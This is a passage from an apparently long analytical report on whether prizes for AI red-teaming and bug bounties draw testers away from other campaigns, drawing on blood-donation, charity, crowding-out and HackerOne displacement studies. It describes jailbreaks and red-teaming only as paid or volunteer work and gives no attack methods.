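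If the fall exactly cancelled the early rise, the other charities neither gained nor lost over the whole period, and the net share was 1. Scharf and colleagues also report, in the summary of the paper's 2017 version, that major appeals raised total donations. This is a much better result for the organiser than that of the blood drives, where neighbouring drives lost donors.

Measuring donations only in the first weeks after an appeal can overstate the lift, as the lift-and-shift example showed, and starting to measure too late can understate it. The example below is invented. Its amounts are in thousands of pounds above or below what each charity would otherwise have received.

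| | First month | Second month | Both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealing charity | +100 | +20 | +120 |
| Other charities | +30 | −30 | 0 |
| Total | +130 | −10 | +120 |

A researcher whose data began in the second month would see the charity that made the appeal gain and the others lose more than it gained. The researcher might conclude that the appeal took the other charities' money. In the same way, a fall in rivals' turnout a month after an AI contest is not enough to show displacement, because the rivals may have gained the same hours earlier.

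For other charities, the early rise is a poor predictor of future income. The American Economic Association (2022), in a summary of its podcast interview, reports Smith's advice that organisations should focus on sustaining their fundraising because of these changes in timing.

The two sets of results may differ because of what the organisers offered. A gift card is available only at certain sites, so it gives donors a reason to choose those sites. An appeal offers no payment, but by describing a need it may make donors think about other good causes as well. Donors can also give to several charities in an afternoon, but can give whole blood only once every eight weeks.

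A cash prize for red-teaming resembles the gift card. The closest equivalent to an appeal would be a public call for help testing a dangerous new model, without higher pay. Such a call might take fewer hours from other campaigns than a prize would, but the charity study did not compare appeals with payments, so it is not evidence for this. The effect of an appeal is also hard to isolate, because large appeals often coincide with widely reported crises that might have increased donations anyway.

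### How red-teamers differ from blood donors

Displacement is probably worse among red-teamers than among blood donors, partly because distance limits it less. Few donors will cross a state for a T-shirt, so blood drives that are far apart rarely draw donors from each other. Most red-teaming contests are online, so a tester can switch contests in minutes, and an organiser trying to identify competing campaigns would have to consider those all over the world.

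Pay also matters more to many testers than a gift card does to a blood donor. Professional bounty hunters depend on it for a living, so they have good reason to compare rates and choose the work that pays most. The largest AI bounties pay tens of thousands of dollars, while the Red Cross experiment offered at most $15. Displacement increased with the value of the reward in the Red Cross data, but those data can't show how much of the gain would be new effort at rewards more than a thousand times as large.

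AI safety evaluation probably also has fewer potential newcomers than blood donation. Most healthy adults could give blood, whereas finding a serious fault in a well-defended AI model takes skill or persistence. A reward is less likely to add hours if almost everyone capable of the work is already busy. This matters more for specialised contests, such as biosafety bounties, than for those with beginners' challenges.

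Word of mouth may also help AI safety evaluations less than it helps blood drives. A blood donor who tells a friend about a gift card loses little, unless the friend takes the last one. A contest entrant who tells another skilled tester about a prize gains a competitor, and a bounty hunter who does so may find that the other tester reports a flaw first. People who test in teams, or who want company, would have less reason to keep quiet. News of a prize shared among many entrants, or of an hourly fee, would probably spread more easily than news of a prize for a single winner.

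The waiting rule works in the opposite direction. Blood donors must wait eight weeks between donations, so a donor who gives at a rewarded drive has to miss any other drive they had planned to attend in that time. Red-teamers have no such wait and can test one company's model on Saturday and another's on Sunday. Tiredness and other commitments still limit how much they test, but those with spare time can join a paid contest without missing the next one. The dip in testing after a contest could therefore be smaller than the dip in donations after a rewarded drive, at least among people who do not already fill their free time with testing.

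Specialised knowledge also discourages some testers from switching campaigns. One blood drive is much like another to a donor, but a tester who has spent months learning how one company's agents work may lose much of that advantage by moving. Testers whose attacks work on many models have less reason to stay.

Units of blood are also much the same wherever they are donated, apart from their type, and a donor who tries harder cannot give a better one. The Red Cross's count of donations therefore measures both the donors' effort and the useful result. Red-teaming findings vary in quality, so a contest organiser needs to record hours and valid findings separately. Rewards did not increase the fraction of would-be donors who were ineligible, but this is weak evidence that bounties would not attract more weak reports. A donor's eligibility depends largely on health and recent donations, whereas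 anyone can submit a weak report in the hope of being paid.

These differences suggest more displacement between simultaneous campaigns among professional online testers than among blood donors. Among hobbyists with free evenings, the absence of a waiting rule could outweigh the other differences. This is a judgement based on how the work differs, since the blood and charity studies included neither kind of tester.

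Even the blood studies cover only part of what donors might have done instead. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* stresses that substitution can happen between activities as well as within one. A person who gives blood for a gift card may skip a morning at a soup kitchen, and records from blood drives would not show that. Likewise, a red-teamer who enters a contest may spend less time on open-source software or unpaid safety research, and even complete contest records would not show the reduction.

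## Experiments on whether pay weakens unpaid willingness

Motivation crowding-out, in which a reward weakens people's willingness to do something unpaid, may explain why some blood donors gave less after a surprise gift. Unlike displacement, which only moves effort between campaigns, it could leave less work done in total than if nobody had offered a reward.

According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, economists test whether pay weakens motivation by studying what people do while the reward is on offer. Psychologists have mostly studied what people do after it ends. A red-teaming prize could weaken people's willingness to work unpaid at either point.

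### Payments too small to help

*Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports two experiments in which a small payment made people do worse. Their 1998 working paper gives the details. In the first experiment, 160 students at the University of Haifa took a 45-minute quiz of 50 questions. All received 60 shekels for coming. One group of 40 earned nothing more, and three other groups of 40 earned an extra 0.1, 1 and 3 shekels per correct answer, respectively.

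In the second experiment, pairs of high-school pupils went from door to door collecting for charity. An experimenter told them that the cause was important and that everyone would be able to see how much each pair collected. Thirty pairs worked unpaid, thirty could expect 1 per cent of what they collected, and thirty could expect 10 per cent.

| Offer | Average result | Scored or collected nothing |
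|---|---|---|
| Quiz, no pay per answer | 28.4 correct | 4 of 40 students |
| Quiz, 0.1 shekel per answer | 23.1 correct | 8 of 40 students |
| Quiz, 1 shekel per answer | 34.7 correct | 0 of 40 students |
| Quiz, 3 shekels per answer | 34.1 correct | 0 of 40 students |
| Collection, no pay | 239 shekels | 3 of 30 pairs |
| Collection, 1 per cent | 154 shekels | 9 of 30 pairs |
| Collection, 10 per cent | 219 shekels | 2 of 30 pairs |

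At the lowest rate, a perfect quiz score was worth 5 shekels, a twelfth of what the students got for turning up. Students offered this rate scored 19 per cent lower on average than those offered nothing for their score, and pairs offered a 1 per cent commission collected 36 per cent less than unpaid pairs. Both results are statistically weak, because chance would produce gaps this large in roughly one experiment in ten even if small payments made no difference. The collection result is weaker still because only two groups of 15 pairs heard each offer, so one unenthusiastic group could have changed the average a good deal.

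Much of the drop in quiz scores came from students who hardly tried. When Gneezy and Rustichini excluded students with fewer than 16 correct answers, the unpaid group averaged 33.1 and the lowest-paid group 30.7, a gap that chance could easily explain. If volunteer red-teamers react the same way, some would drop out rather than all of them working a little less. But in the donation experiment, the keenest pupils were affected too. The ten best pairs paid 1 per cent of what they raised collected an average of 316 shekels, while the ten best unpaid pairs averaged 439.

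The quiz is weak evidence about hours worked, since students had to stay until the end to receive any money. The drop was in how hard they worked during a fixed 45 minutes. The collection comes closer to measuring hours, because pairs that visited more houses usually collected more.

Gneezy and Rustichini argue that any payment changes what people think they have agreed to. In their account, the unpaid pupils were doing a good deed, while those offered 1 per cent weighed the money against the trouble and found it too little. People who set pay don't seem to expect this reaction. Gneezy and Rustichini told 53 other students that they would earn 1 shekel for each of a quiz-taker's correct answers, and asked whether they would pass on a tenth of it to the quiz-taker. Forty-six chose to, which led to a worse result than paying nothing. The organiser of a volunteer testing project could make the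 same mistake by offering a token fee.

*Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024) describes a larger, revised version of the collection experiment with 245 pairs of pupils, in which pairs paid a 1 per cent commission again collected less than pairs with no incentive. The researchers told the pupils that the commission did not come out of the charities' money, so reluctance to take money from a good cause probably doesn't explain the difference. Pairs did best when they received no money but heard more about the importance of the task and were promised public recognition.

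### Seven dollars for new blood donors in Sweden

Mellström and Johannesson (2008), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, offered 262 students in Gothenburg the health examination that Swedes must pass before giving blood. The examination took about half an hour, including the bus ride. They randomly assigned the students to three rooms. They offered no payment in the first room, 50 kronor (about $7) in the second, and a choice between keeping the 50 kronor and giving it to a children's cancer charity in the third.

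| Share agreeing to the examination | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor or charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| Women (153) | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| Men (109) | about a third | about a third | about a third |

The differences for the whole group could be due to chance. Among women alone, the drop from 52 to 30 per cent is significant at the 5 per cent level, and so is the recovery when they could give the money away. People usually cite this result, but Mellström and Johannesson had not set out to compare women with men and say their sample was too small for it. Their direct test of whether the two sexes reacted differently to payment was significant only at the 10 per cent level. A later review, discussed below, reports that larger studies have not reproduced the difference.

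The charity option is more informative than the difference between men and women. Any student who took the cash could have given it to charity afterwards, so the third offer had no extra financial value. But it let students show, to themselves or others, that they were not doing it for the money, and 29 of the 39 who accepted that offer gave the 50 kronor away. This fits Bénabou and Tirole's theory that pay hides good motives. It fits less well with the idea that money spoils people's enjoyment of helping, because the plain payment and the charity option both offered money. None of the students who refused the plain payment said the money was their reason, although people who care about looking generous might not admit it.

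### Why blood donors in the field responded differently

By contrast, *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations*, a 2013 review in *Science* by Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, found that all but one of 19 rewards raised blood donations. Blood services in the United States, Argentina, Switzerland and Italy had offered these rewards to real donors, and they ranged from T-shirts to a paid day off work. The paid day off, offered in Italy, was the most generous and led to a 40 per cent rise in annual donations, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research*.

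Macis argues on a World Bank blog that earlier research gave a different answer because much of it asked people how they would react to a hypothetical reward, and people predict their own behaviour badly. Free cholesterol tests were among the most popular rewards in surveys but the only one that had no effect in the field. A survey about a nuclear waste site, often cited as evidence of crowding-out, has the same problem. Support for having the site nearby fell from about 50 per cent to about 25 per cent when the question mentioned compensation, but that compensation was also hypothetical.

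Macis also argues that people who know a researcher is watching care more about how others see them. Donors at an ordinary blood drive did not know they were being studied. Earlier research often tested cash, while the rewards in the field were gifts, which donors may take as thanks. The early field experiments also had faults. In one from 1973, an offer of compensation encouraged people who had never given blood and discouraged those who had. But the researcher had mentioned compensation while recruiting, which may have influenced who took part.

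These arguments apply only partly to Gneezy and Rustichini, whose pupils collected money for real charities, and to Mellström and Johannesson, whose students got on a real bus. Like the older research, these experiments used small samples, paid in cash, and studied people who knew somebody would look at what they did.

The count of successful rewards is also limited because it gives a T-shirt the same weight as a day off, and because much of the evidence comes from the three economists' own studies. In the Argentine trial reported in *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues found that only the higher-valued rewards brought in more blood, so small rewards may achieve less than the count suggests.

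Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013), in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, reached a less favourable verdict. They pooled five experiments, accepting only published randomised ones. The odds of giving blood were 1.22 times as high with a reward as without one, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.63. They concluded that incentives had no impact, but an interval that wide is also compatible with a substantial increase. They also excluded observational evidence, such as the Italian day off. The two reviews agree on crowding-out, since neither found that rewards reduced the supply of blood.

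Payment can crowd out unpaid willingness even when total participation rises. In a 2026 laboratory experiment, Kahn and Chib asked people whether they would put up with physical discomfort to earn money for a charity, sometimes with a payment for themselves as well. The personal payment made people more willing to take part, but it also made the size of the charity's gain matter less to them. Suppose that a personal payment alone would bring in 20 more volunteers, and a larger gift to charity alone would also bring in 20. Together they might bring in only 30, with the other 10 lost to crowding-out. An organiser who added the payment would still see only an increase in volunteers.

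### After the reward ends

The psychological research began with a 1971 experiment by Edward Deci, which Gneezy and Rustichini describe. College students played with a construction puzzle called Soma in three sessions, and Deci paid one group for solutions in the second session only. In the third, when nobody was paid, that group spent less time on the puzzle than students who had never been paid.

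Trying to break a chatbot for fun is more like playing with a Soma puzzle than giving blood, so this line of research may matter more for red-teaming than its age suggests. Later experiments found that interest fell when pay depended on performance, as it does in a bug bounty. Interest did not fall when people received a fixed sum regardless of performance, or when they learned of the reward only after finishing. The result for unexpected rewards is hard to reconcile with the Red Cross donors who gave less after a surprise gift. Encouraging comments raised interest and discouraging ones lowered it, which may be relevant to how a bounty programme words its rejections.

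These experiments usually gave a reward only once, and critics objected at the time that little could be learned about long-run effects from a single reward. The experiments also did not test whether students who lost interest in Soma would have lost interest in a different puzzle too. This second gap matters more for evaluation as a whole, because other campaigns would lose volunteers if pay from one laboratory weakened testers' interest in unpaid testing generally, but not if it weakened only their interest in that laboratory's models.

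Meier (2007), in *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?*, followed people for much longer. Each semester, students at the University of Zurich decide whether to give 7 francs to a student loan fund and 5 francs to a fund that supports foreign students, on top of their fees. For one semester, Meier offered 600 randomly chosen students a match, in which an anonymous donor would add 3 or 6 francs if they gave to both funds. The analysis compares 532 of them with 10,847 other students. The match money went to the funds, not the students, so the experiment tests a temporary incentive more than it tests pay.

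During the offer, the share of students giving to both funds rose by 1.7 percentage points in the matched group and fell by 2.7 points among the others. One semester later, the matched group was 4.1 points more likely than the others to give nothing, compared with a gap of about one point before the experiment. Two semesters after the offer, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

Students who had always given the full 12 francs could not give more during the match, so they could not have brought any giving forward from the next semester. Yet in that semester, those who had received the offer gave an average of 10.6 francs, against 11.1 francs for those who had not. Meier therefore rules out time-shifting as the explanation for this group's lower giving. Some may have been waiting for another match, or may have taken the offer as a sign that few others were giving. The experiment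 cannot separate these reasons from a loss of goodwill.

Meier estimates that matched students each gave about 0.20 francs more during the offer, and about 0.45 francs less in total over the next three semesters, than their earlier giving and the trend among other students would predict. That is a net loss of about a quarter of a franc per student, but its size is very uncertain because none of the four semesters' estimates is distinguishable from zero on its own.

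The Red Cross gift-card experiment, however, found no long-term effect, and the *Science* review found no fall in donations after rewards ended. Meier also cites two earlier studies in which people gave no less to other causes after an incentive ended. A temporary dip after a reward is plausible, but there is much less reason to expect a permanent one.

### Awards and badges

An organiser who worries about cash can offer recognition instead. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) gave purely symbolic awards to randomly chosen newcomers on Wikipedia, which had trouble keeping new editors. Recipients were more likely to remain active, and the effect lasted for the next four quarters. The editors used pseudonyms and had only just joined, so the awards worked without helping anyone's career, according to Innovation Growth Lab's *Fostering Public Good Contributions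 with Symbolic Awards*.

This was probably a rise in total activity on Wikipedia, because people stayed who would otherwise have left. The rise in hours may have been small, though. In the trial's record at Innovation Growth Lab, an editor counts as retained with any activity in a month, so a single correction counts as much as a week of writing. The data come from Wikipedia's logs, which don't record whether the editors gave up another volunteer project to stay.

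Badges on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, have a different purpose. Users earn a badge by doing a specified thing often enough. *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson and colleagues, 2013) found that these badges drew activity towards the action that earned them. This changed the mix of what users did, but it isn't enough to show that they did more overall. A red-teaming leaderboard that counts successful jailbreaks is like a Stack Overflow badge, and could produce more jailbreaks from the same number of hours. Thanking new testers after their first month, without having set them a target, is closer to what Gallus did.

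### Which red-teaming volunteers are most at risk

Pay is most likely to crowd out unpaid willingness when it is small compared with the trouble involved, when people see the work as a good deed, and when the reward is temporary. Of these conditions, red-teaming campaigns most often meet the last, because contests end and developers sometimes close or restrict a bounty after a few months.

Small pay is a less common problem. A $50,000 bounty is unlikely to insult anyone. But few entrants win anything, and if 1,000 people each spent 40 hours competing for a $300,000 pool, they would earn an average of $7.50 an hour. Entrants may not think of this as low pay, because the chance of a large prize can excite them in a way that a tenth of a shekel does not. These experiments give most reason to avoid payments like a flat $20 for an evening's testing, which lack that appeal.

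The good-deed condition applies to some red-teamers but not others. Someone who reports dangerous answers as a public service resembles the Gothenburg students, and an option to give the reward to charity might help to keep them. Someone who enjoys the challenge resembles Deci's puzzle-solvers. Publicity probably makes crowding-out worse for the first group, but crowding-out can happen without it, since Meier's students made their decisions anonymously at home. Professional bounty hunters already treat testing as paid work, so they learn nothing new about it from an offer of pay. IZA World of Labor lists familiarity with incentives among the factors that determine whether a reward scheme succeeds, and most people in software security have known about bounties for years.

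*The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior* reports three experiments with 2,203 adults and a donation campaign among 22,468 university alumni. Drawing attention to an incentive worked better on people who cared less about the cause. A laboratory might therefore put the prize at the top of an advertisement to strangers and lower down in a message to its existing volunteers.

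Total effort would fall only if volunteers withdrew more hours than the reward added. If a prize adds 120 hours a month and volunteers had been giving 400, they would have to cut their work by more than 30 per cent. The pupils on a 1 per cent commission collected 36 per cent less than the unpaid pupils, so a loss of that size is possible, but those pupils had been offered the low pay themselves. Many volunteer red-teamers would only see other people being paid. Neither Mellström and Johannesson's experiment nor Meier's shows how volunteers react to that, because the first kept paid and unpaid students in separate rooms and the students in the second rarely discussed the funds with each other.

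## Competition between bug bounty programmes for the same researchers

People who already test software for money have little unpaid goodwill to lose, but they can easily take their hours elsewhere. Bug bounty platforms, the websites where companies list programmes for security researchers, are the closest recorded case to competition between AI red-teaming campaigns, because the same skilled people choose among many paying programmes. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul et al., 2023) reports that the two largest platforms, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, host about 3,300 programmes. These programmes compete for productive researchers, and older ones struggle to keep theirs.

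Walshe and Simpson (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, collected public data from HackerOne and Bugcrowd. They found that HackerOne's top 100 researchers had submitted 40,690 of its almost 72,000 reports, and that Bugcrowd's top ten had contributed to an average of 118 programmes each. In the model of one person and several campaigns, someone who divided their time among that many programmes would take nearly all of a target campaign's extra hours from the others, unless working longer hours in total hardly tired them. Bugcrowd's top ten probably worked on far fewer than 118 programmes at any one time.

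The vast majority of bug bounty researchers work part time, and 27 per cent are full-time students, according to HackerOne figures quoted by Sridhar and Ng (2021) in *Hacking for good*. They may have spare hours that a reward could attract without taking effort from other programmes.

### Why researchers leave older programmes

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) found that in public programmes on HackerOne, the chance of discovering a bug falls roughly as t^−0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. Each doubling of a programme's age therefore cuts that chance by about a quarter.

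| Month after launch | Discovery rate compared with the first month |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 64% |
| 6 | 49% |
| 12 | 37% |
| 24 | 28% |

Bugs that researchers find later earn more on average, but the average reward would have to be 2.7 times as high in month 12 as in month 1 to make up for the slower rate of discovery. Maillart and colleagues also found that each researcher can expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. They attribute this to each person's particular mix of skills and habits, which exposes some bugs and not others. A programme therefore needs new researchers, and its existing ones do better by moving to another programme.

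Duplicate reports add to the pressure on researchers to leave a programme. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts duplicates at 30 to 40 per cent of submissions. A researcher can spend weeks on a duplicate and earn nothing, so many hurry to new programmes that have easier bugs or pay more. HackerOne advises researchers in *The HackerOne Success Index* that most programmes raise their rewards as the quality of reports improves, which gives researchers a reason to stay.

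Walshe and Simpson saw less decay. They charted the cumulative reports of six programmes and found a fairly constant rate after an early burst, which they attributed to automated tools that quickly find common flaws. The two results are closer than they look, because under t^−0.4 the rate halves in the first six months but falls by only a quarter between month 12 and month 24, which is hard to see on a cumulative chart.

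The decay also makes reports a misleading measure of displacement. Suppose a researcher finds one bug for every ten hours spent on a new programme, and the decay applies to each hour of work. If they move 100 hours there from a two-year-old programme, the old programme loses about three findings and the new one gains ten. Total findings rise by about seven with no increase in hours worked. The net share is 0.72 in findings but zero in hours. The platform studies all count reports, so they could show a large net gain even if every hour came from another programme.

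### Reports lost when a new programme opens

Maillart and colleagues used regressions to compare existing programmes' monthly reports with the number of programmes that opened. Across four versions of the analysis, each new programme went with 1.2 to 2.3 fewer monthly reports at an existing one. In two of the four, the loss varied with the existing programme's age, so the headline figure applies only to a programme that has itself just opened. The fourth version estimates:

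change in an existing programme's monthly reports = −1.236 + 0.0755 × its age in months

At launch, a programme loses about 1.2 reports for each new rival. At eight months it loses about 0.6, and at 16 months the loss reaches zero. Perhaps the researchers who chase new programmes have already left the older ones, which then have few left to lose. The formula predicts that a two-year-old programme gains about 0.6 reports, but this may only be because an upward-sloping straight line has to cross zero somewhere.

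The paper does not make entirely clear which programmes its estimates cover. It describes 35 programmes with disclosed rewards and 45 without, and its regressions use 1,212 monthly observations of individual programmes. Over about 26 months, 35 programmes would produce at most 910 observations, so the regressions probably include many of the other 45. They could include all 80 if the programmes averaged about 15 months each. This affects how to interpret the result, because programmes that pay nothing, or do not publish what they pay, may lose researchers more easily. At the Red Cross, drives without rewards lost the most donors.

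The estimated losses are also very large for the size of the platform. Walshe and Simpson cite an earlier count of about 400 reports a month in 2015, when HackerOne had 82 programmes, which is about five reports per programme. If 80 programmes opened over 26 months, there were about three launches a month. With a loss of 1.2 to 2.3 reports per launch, an existing programme would have lost four to seven reports a month, about as many as it received. Displacement on this scale is possible on a young platform where everyone watches for launches, but the estimates could also reflect something else that happened in months with many launches. The fourth version also implies much smaller losses at programmes that are several months old.

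### A test that used news of data breaches

Sridhar and Ng had better data than Maillart and colleagues. HackerOne gave them internal records from August 2014 to January 2020, with over 3,800 monthly observations. The records covered public programmes, which anyone on the platform can join, and private ones, which are invitation-only. All the programmes had started as private, offered cash and paid HackerOne to manage them.

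Sridhar and Ng objected that Maillart and colleagues could not tell cause from effect. Companies may join HackerOne because existing programmes are receiving many reports, so the number of reports could affect the number of new programmes as well as the reverse. Sridhar and Ng needed a reason for companies to join that was unrelated to how well the platform was doing. They chose news of data breaches, which might persuade a company's board to pay for a bug bounty.

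They first predict the number of new programmes each month from the number of breaches reported in the United States over the previous nine months. They then compare existing programmes' reports with this predicted number instead of the actual one. In a third version, they also compare each programme only with itself at other times, so that permanent differences between programmes cannot affect the result.

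| Method | Change in an existing programme's monthly reports per new programme | Standard error | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | −0.038 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Breach news | −0.067 | 0.08 | No |
| Breach news, each programme compared with itself | −0.148 | 0.16 | No |

Sridhar and Ng found no evidence that new programmes dramatically reduced reports at existing ones. They suggested that HackerOne had recruited more researchers and persuaded them to spend more time on the platform.

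An earlier version of the work, Sridhar's (2019) Stanford thesis, also called *Hacking for Good*, reached the opposite conclusion, that new programmes did reduce reports to existing ones. The thesis also did not confirm the 2021 paper's finding that programmes receive fewer reports as they age. Extra months of data may explain both changes, but the changes are a reason to treat either conclusion cautiously.

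Breach news is also an imperfect test, because a famous breach may attract new people to security research as well as companies to HackerOne. Their reports would replace some of those that existing programmes lost, so the analysis would understate displacement. Breach counts also change only from month to month, so the data contain about 66 different values, not 3,800. This is probably one reason the estimates are so imprecise.

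HackerOne funded the study, employed Ng and had previously employed Sridhar. They report that they had full academic freedom, but a platform that sells bounty programmes has an interest in the conclusion that new clients do little harm to existing ones.

### Adding up small losses

An estimate of −0.038 means that an existing programme loses about one report for every 26 new programmes that open, which no security team would notice. But every existing programme may lose reports at this rate. The sample contains about 58 programmes in an average month (3,800 observations divided by 66 months). If each loses 0.038 reports, a single launch reduces the group's total by about 2.2 reports.

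The median programme in the sample receives four valid reports a month. If a new programme also receives four, more than half of them have come from other programmes, and the net share is 0.45. The mean, based on the sample's roughly 50,000 reports, is about 13 a month, because a few busy programmes receive a large share of all reports. If the new programme receives 13, the net share is 0.83. It could be higher still in a launch month, since Walshe and Simpson mention that the delivery company Postmates received 75 valid reports in its first week. Measured in reports, a small programme's launch could therefore mostly displace work from other programmes, while a large programme's launch could mostly add new work.

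The breach-news estimates are larger but much less certain. The best estimate of −0.067 comes to about four lost reports across the 58 programmes. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.224 to +0.090, or from 13 reports lost to five gained. A loss of 13 would cancel out all the reports an average new programme receives, while a gain of five would mean that launches help the rest of the platform. The estimate of −0.148 comes to about nine lost reports, with a range from 27 lost to ten gained. Neither estimate is statistically significant, and the data cannot rule out either zero or complete displacement.

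Sridhar and Ng also report eight estimates from checks with slightly different data or methods, all negative. This supports displacement only modestly, because the checks reuse the same months and programmes.

Multiplying by 58 gives only a rough estimate of the total. It assumes that programmes of every size and age lose the same number of reports, and that the number of programmes stayed near its average for five and a half years. It also leaves out programmes that HackerOne did not manage, those that paid nothing, and all programmes on Bugcrowd or other platforms. If these programmes also lost reports, the true total is larger.

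A programme that opens in January still competes for researchers in June, but the analysis counts it only as a January launch, so it could also miss reports that other programmes lose to it later. Sridhar and Ng estimate that a programme older than three quarters of the others receives 2.56 fewer reports a month than one older than only a quarter of them. They attribute this to bugs becoming harder to find, but some of the difference could be displacement by the rivals that accumulate as a programme gets older.

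### Why the two studies disagree

The gap between the two studies is too large to be sampling error. Maillart and colleagues' lowest estimate is more than 30 times Sridhar and Ng's simple estimate, and it lies well outside the intervals around both breach-news estimates.

Reverse causation is unlikely to explain the gap. If companies join when existing programmes are receiving many reports, launches will coincide with busy months. This would make displacement look smaller than it is, so correcting for it should have increased the losses Maillart and colleagues estimated. Sridhar and Ng's estimates became more negative when they tried to correct for it. Reverse causation could exaggerate displacement only if companies joined after a busy period, when reports were already falling.

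Private programmes may explain part of it. Maillart and colleagues covered only public programmes, but 79 per cent of HackerOne's programmes were private in the latest figures available to Sridhar and Ng. Sridhar and Ng argue that private programmes have a more stable group of researchers, who may be slower to leave when a rival opens. Opening a programme to everyone brings more people but also far more invalid reports, and Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer (2025) treat the decision to open as a trade-off between researchers' engagement and the programme's efficiency. An organiser with a small invited group might therefore lose less to a rival's launch than one whose contest is open to all.

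The growth of the platform probably matters more. When there are more programmes, a launch takes fewer reports from each. Maillart and colleagues' data included about 47 programmes in an average month, so a loss of 1.2 reports at each comes to 56. If the same 56 reports came from 1,000 programmes, each would lose 0.056, which is close to Sridhar and Ng's estimates. HackerOne did grow to more than 1,400 participating organisations. The two studies could therefore be consistent with similar total displacement per launch. However, 56 reports is far more than an average programme receives in a month, and only a large launch would attract so many.

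Growth may also have reduced displacement itself, by bringing in more researchers. Walshe and Simpson found that HackerOne went from 82 public programmes to 212 between 2015 and early 2019, while monthly reports rose from 400 to over 2,500. Monthly reports per programme more than doubled, from about five to about 12. At Intigriti, another bug bounty platform, programmes rose by 48 per cent in a year, while registered researchers and monthly submissions each rose by 43 per cent, according to the company's *The Ethical Hacker Insights Report 2022* (2022). Submissions per programme therefore fell by about 3 per cent. In the same report, 23 per cent of Intigriti's researchers named the larger choice of programmes as a key reason for spending more time on bounties.

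These figures show that a platform can add programmes without leaving the existing ones short of researchers. Advertising or higher bounties could have attracted researchers and companies at the same time, so the figures don't show that the new programmes caused the growth. Researchers may also have moved the extra hours to Intigriti from HackerOne, and no published study appears to follow the same researchers from one platform to another.

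The Covid-19 pandemic gives a clearer example of new effort. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (2022) reports a large increase in submissions and new researchers at Bugcrowd after many people lost their jobs or went on leave. The study compares March to May of each year from 2017 to 2021, according to a column from CEPR, a network of economists. Because the pandemic affected every platform at once, most of Bugcrowd's gain probably came from time freed from ordinary jobs rather than from rival bounties. This suggests that many researchers would do more bounty work if they had more free time.

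### A weak response to pay

Sridhar and Ng also made what they describe as the first academic estimate of how strongly bounty researchers respond to pay. They estimated that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to bounty size is between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median programme. If a programme that receives four reports a month doubled its average bounty, it would receive only about half a report more each month.

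Because higher pay brings a programme so few extra reports, it cannot take many reports from other programmes or add much new effort.

Sridhar and Ng's estimate is probably too low because they could not adjust for the severity of bugs. Severe bugs pay more but take longer to find, so a programme whose researchers were working on them would have a high average bounty and few reports, even if the money had attracted many hours of work. The estimate also cannot isolate the effect of a deliberate change in pay, such as the one at Google that Wang and colleagues studied, because it compares average bounties.

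The average may hide a strong response among the best researchers. HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that beginners care least about pay because they want experience, while top researchers have more options and respond more to pay. Jack Cable, a top researcher, told Sridhar that Google attracted him by paying established researchers a retainer plus bonuses. Since the top 7 per cent of researchers supply nearly 40 per cent of valid reports, a few of them moving to a better-paid programme could seriously harm the programmes they left. Mårten Mickos, then HackerOne's chief executive, was less worried, arguing that researchers take two or three years to build a reputation, so companies with less money can still attract those who are building one.

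### How far bounty platforms resemble AI red-teaming

AI developers replace their models often, and each new model gives testers new faults to find. If the rate of discovery falls over time in AI systems as it does in software, testers have a strong reason to leave an older model's campaign when a new one opens. An organiser that announces a reward and a new model together could mistake this shift for an effect of the reward. Some attacks also work on several models. A tester can try a successful jailbreak in a second campaign within minutes, so reports there may rise even if testers move few of their hours to it.

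AI contests end, unlike standing bounties, so changes in when researchers do their work may matter more for them. The HackerOne studies cannot measure these changes because they look only at the month a programme opens.

AI red-teaming has far fewer campaigns than HackerOne has programmes, so reports lost to a new campaign should be easier to detect. If a new AI contest took 13 reports from five others, each would lose two or three, which their organisers might notice. If the same 13 reports came from 58 programmes, each would lose less than a quarter of a report on average.

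AI safety campaigns probably differ from HackerOne most in their supply of people. HackerOne had 450,000 registered researchers, many of them beginners or students, and it could keep recruiting as it added programmes. Even so, Sridhar and Ng warned that HackerOne and its rivals might eventually exhaust the talent pool, after which new programmes would take far more from existing ones. Specialised AI campaigns, such as biosafety bounties, may already be near that point, so they probably displace more effort than the HackerOne averages suggest. Those averages are a better guide to an open jailbreaking contest.

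## What happened when single bounty programmes changed their pay

The HackerOne studies compared programmes whose rewards differed for many reasons, including how hard their bugs were to find. A programme that changes its pay on a known date allows a cleaner before-and-after comparison, because the software and most of the researchers stay the same. Wang and colleagues studied one such change, Google's pay rise of July 2024. In 2026 several other programmes cut or ended their rewards after AI tools flooded them with reports, but there is much less data on what followed.

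### Google's pay rise of July 2024

Google runs separate bounties for different groups of products. It raised the highest reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010, after rewards there had barely changed since 2013. The largest increases went to Tier 0, which covers applications where a flaw could have global impact. Rewards for Tier 3, which covers less important applications, did not change.

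Wang and colleagues counted 957 distinct security flaws, reported by 487 people between January 2023 and December 2024. Google moved its Cloud products into a separate programme with similar rewards in October 2024, so the researchers combined the two programmes to cover the same software throughout. They ended the count in December 2024 because, in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple changed their own bounties and AI tools for finding bugs spread.

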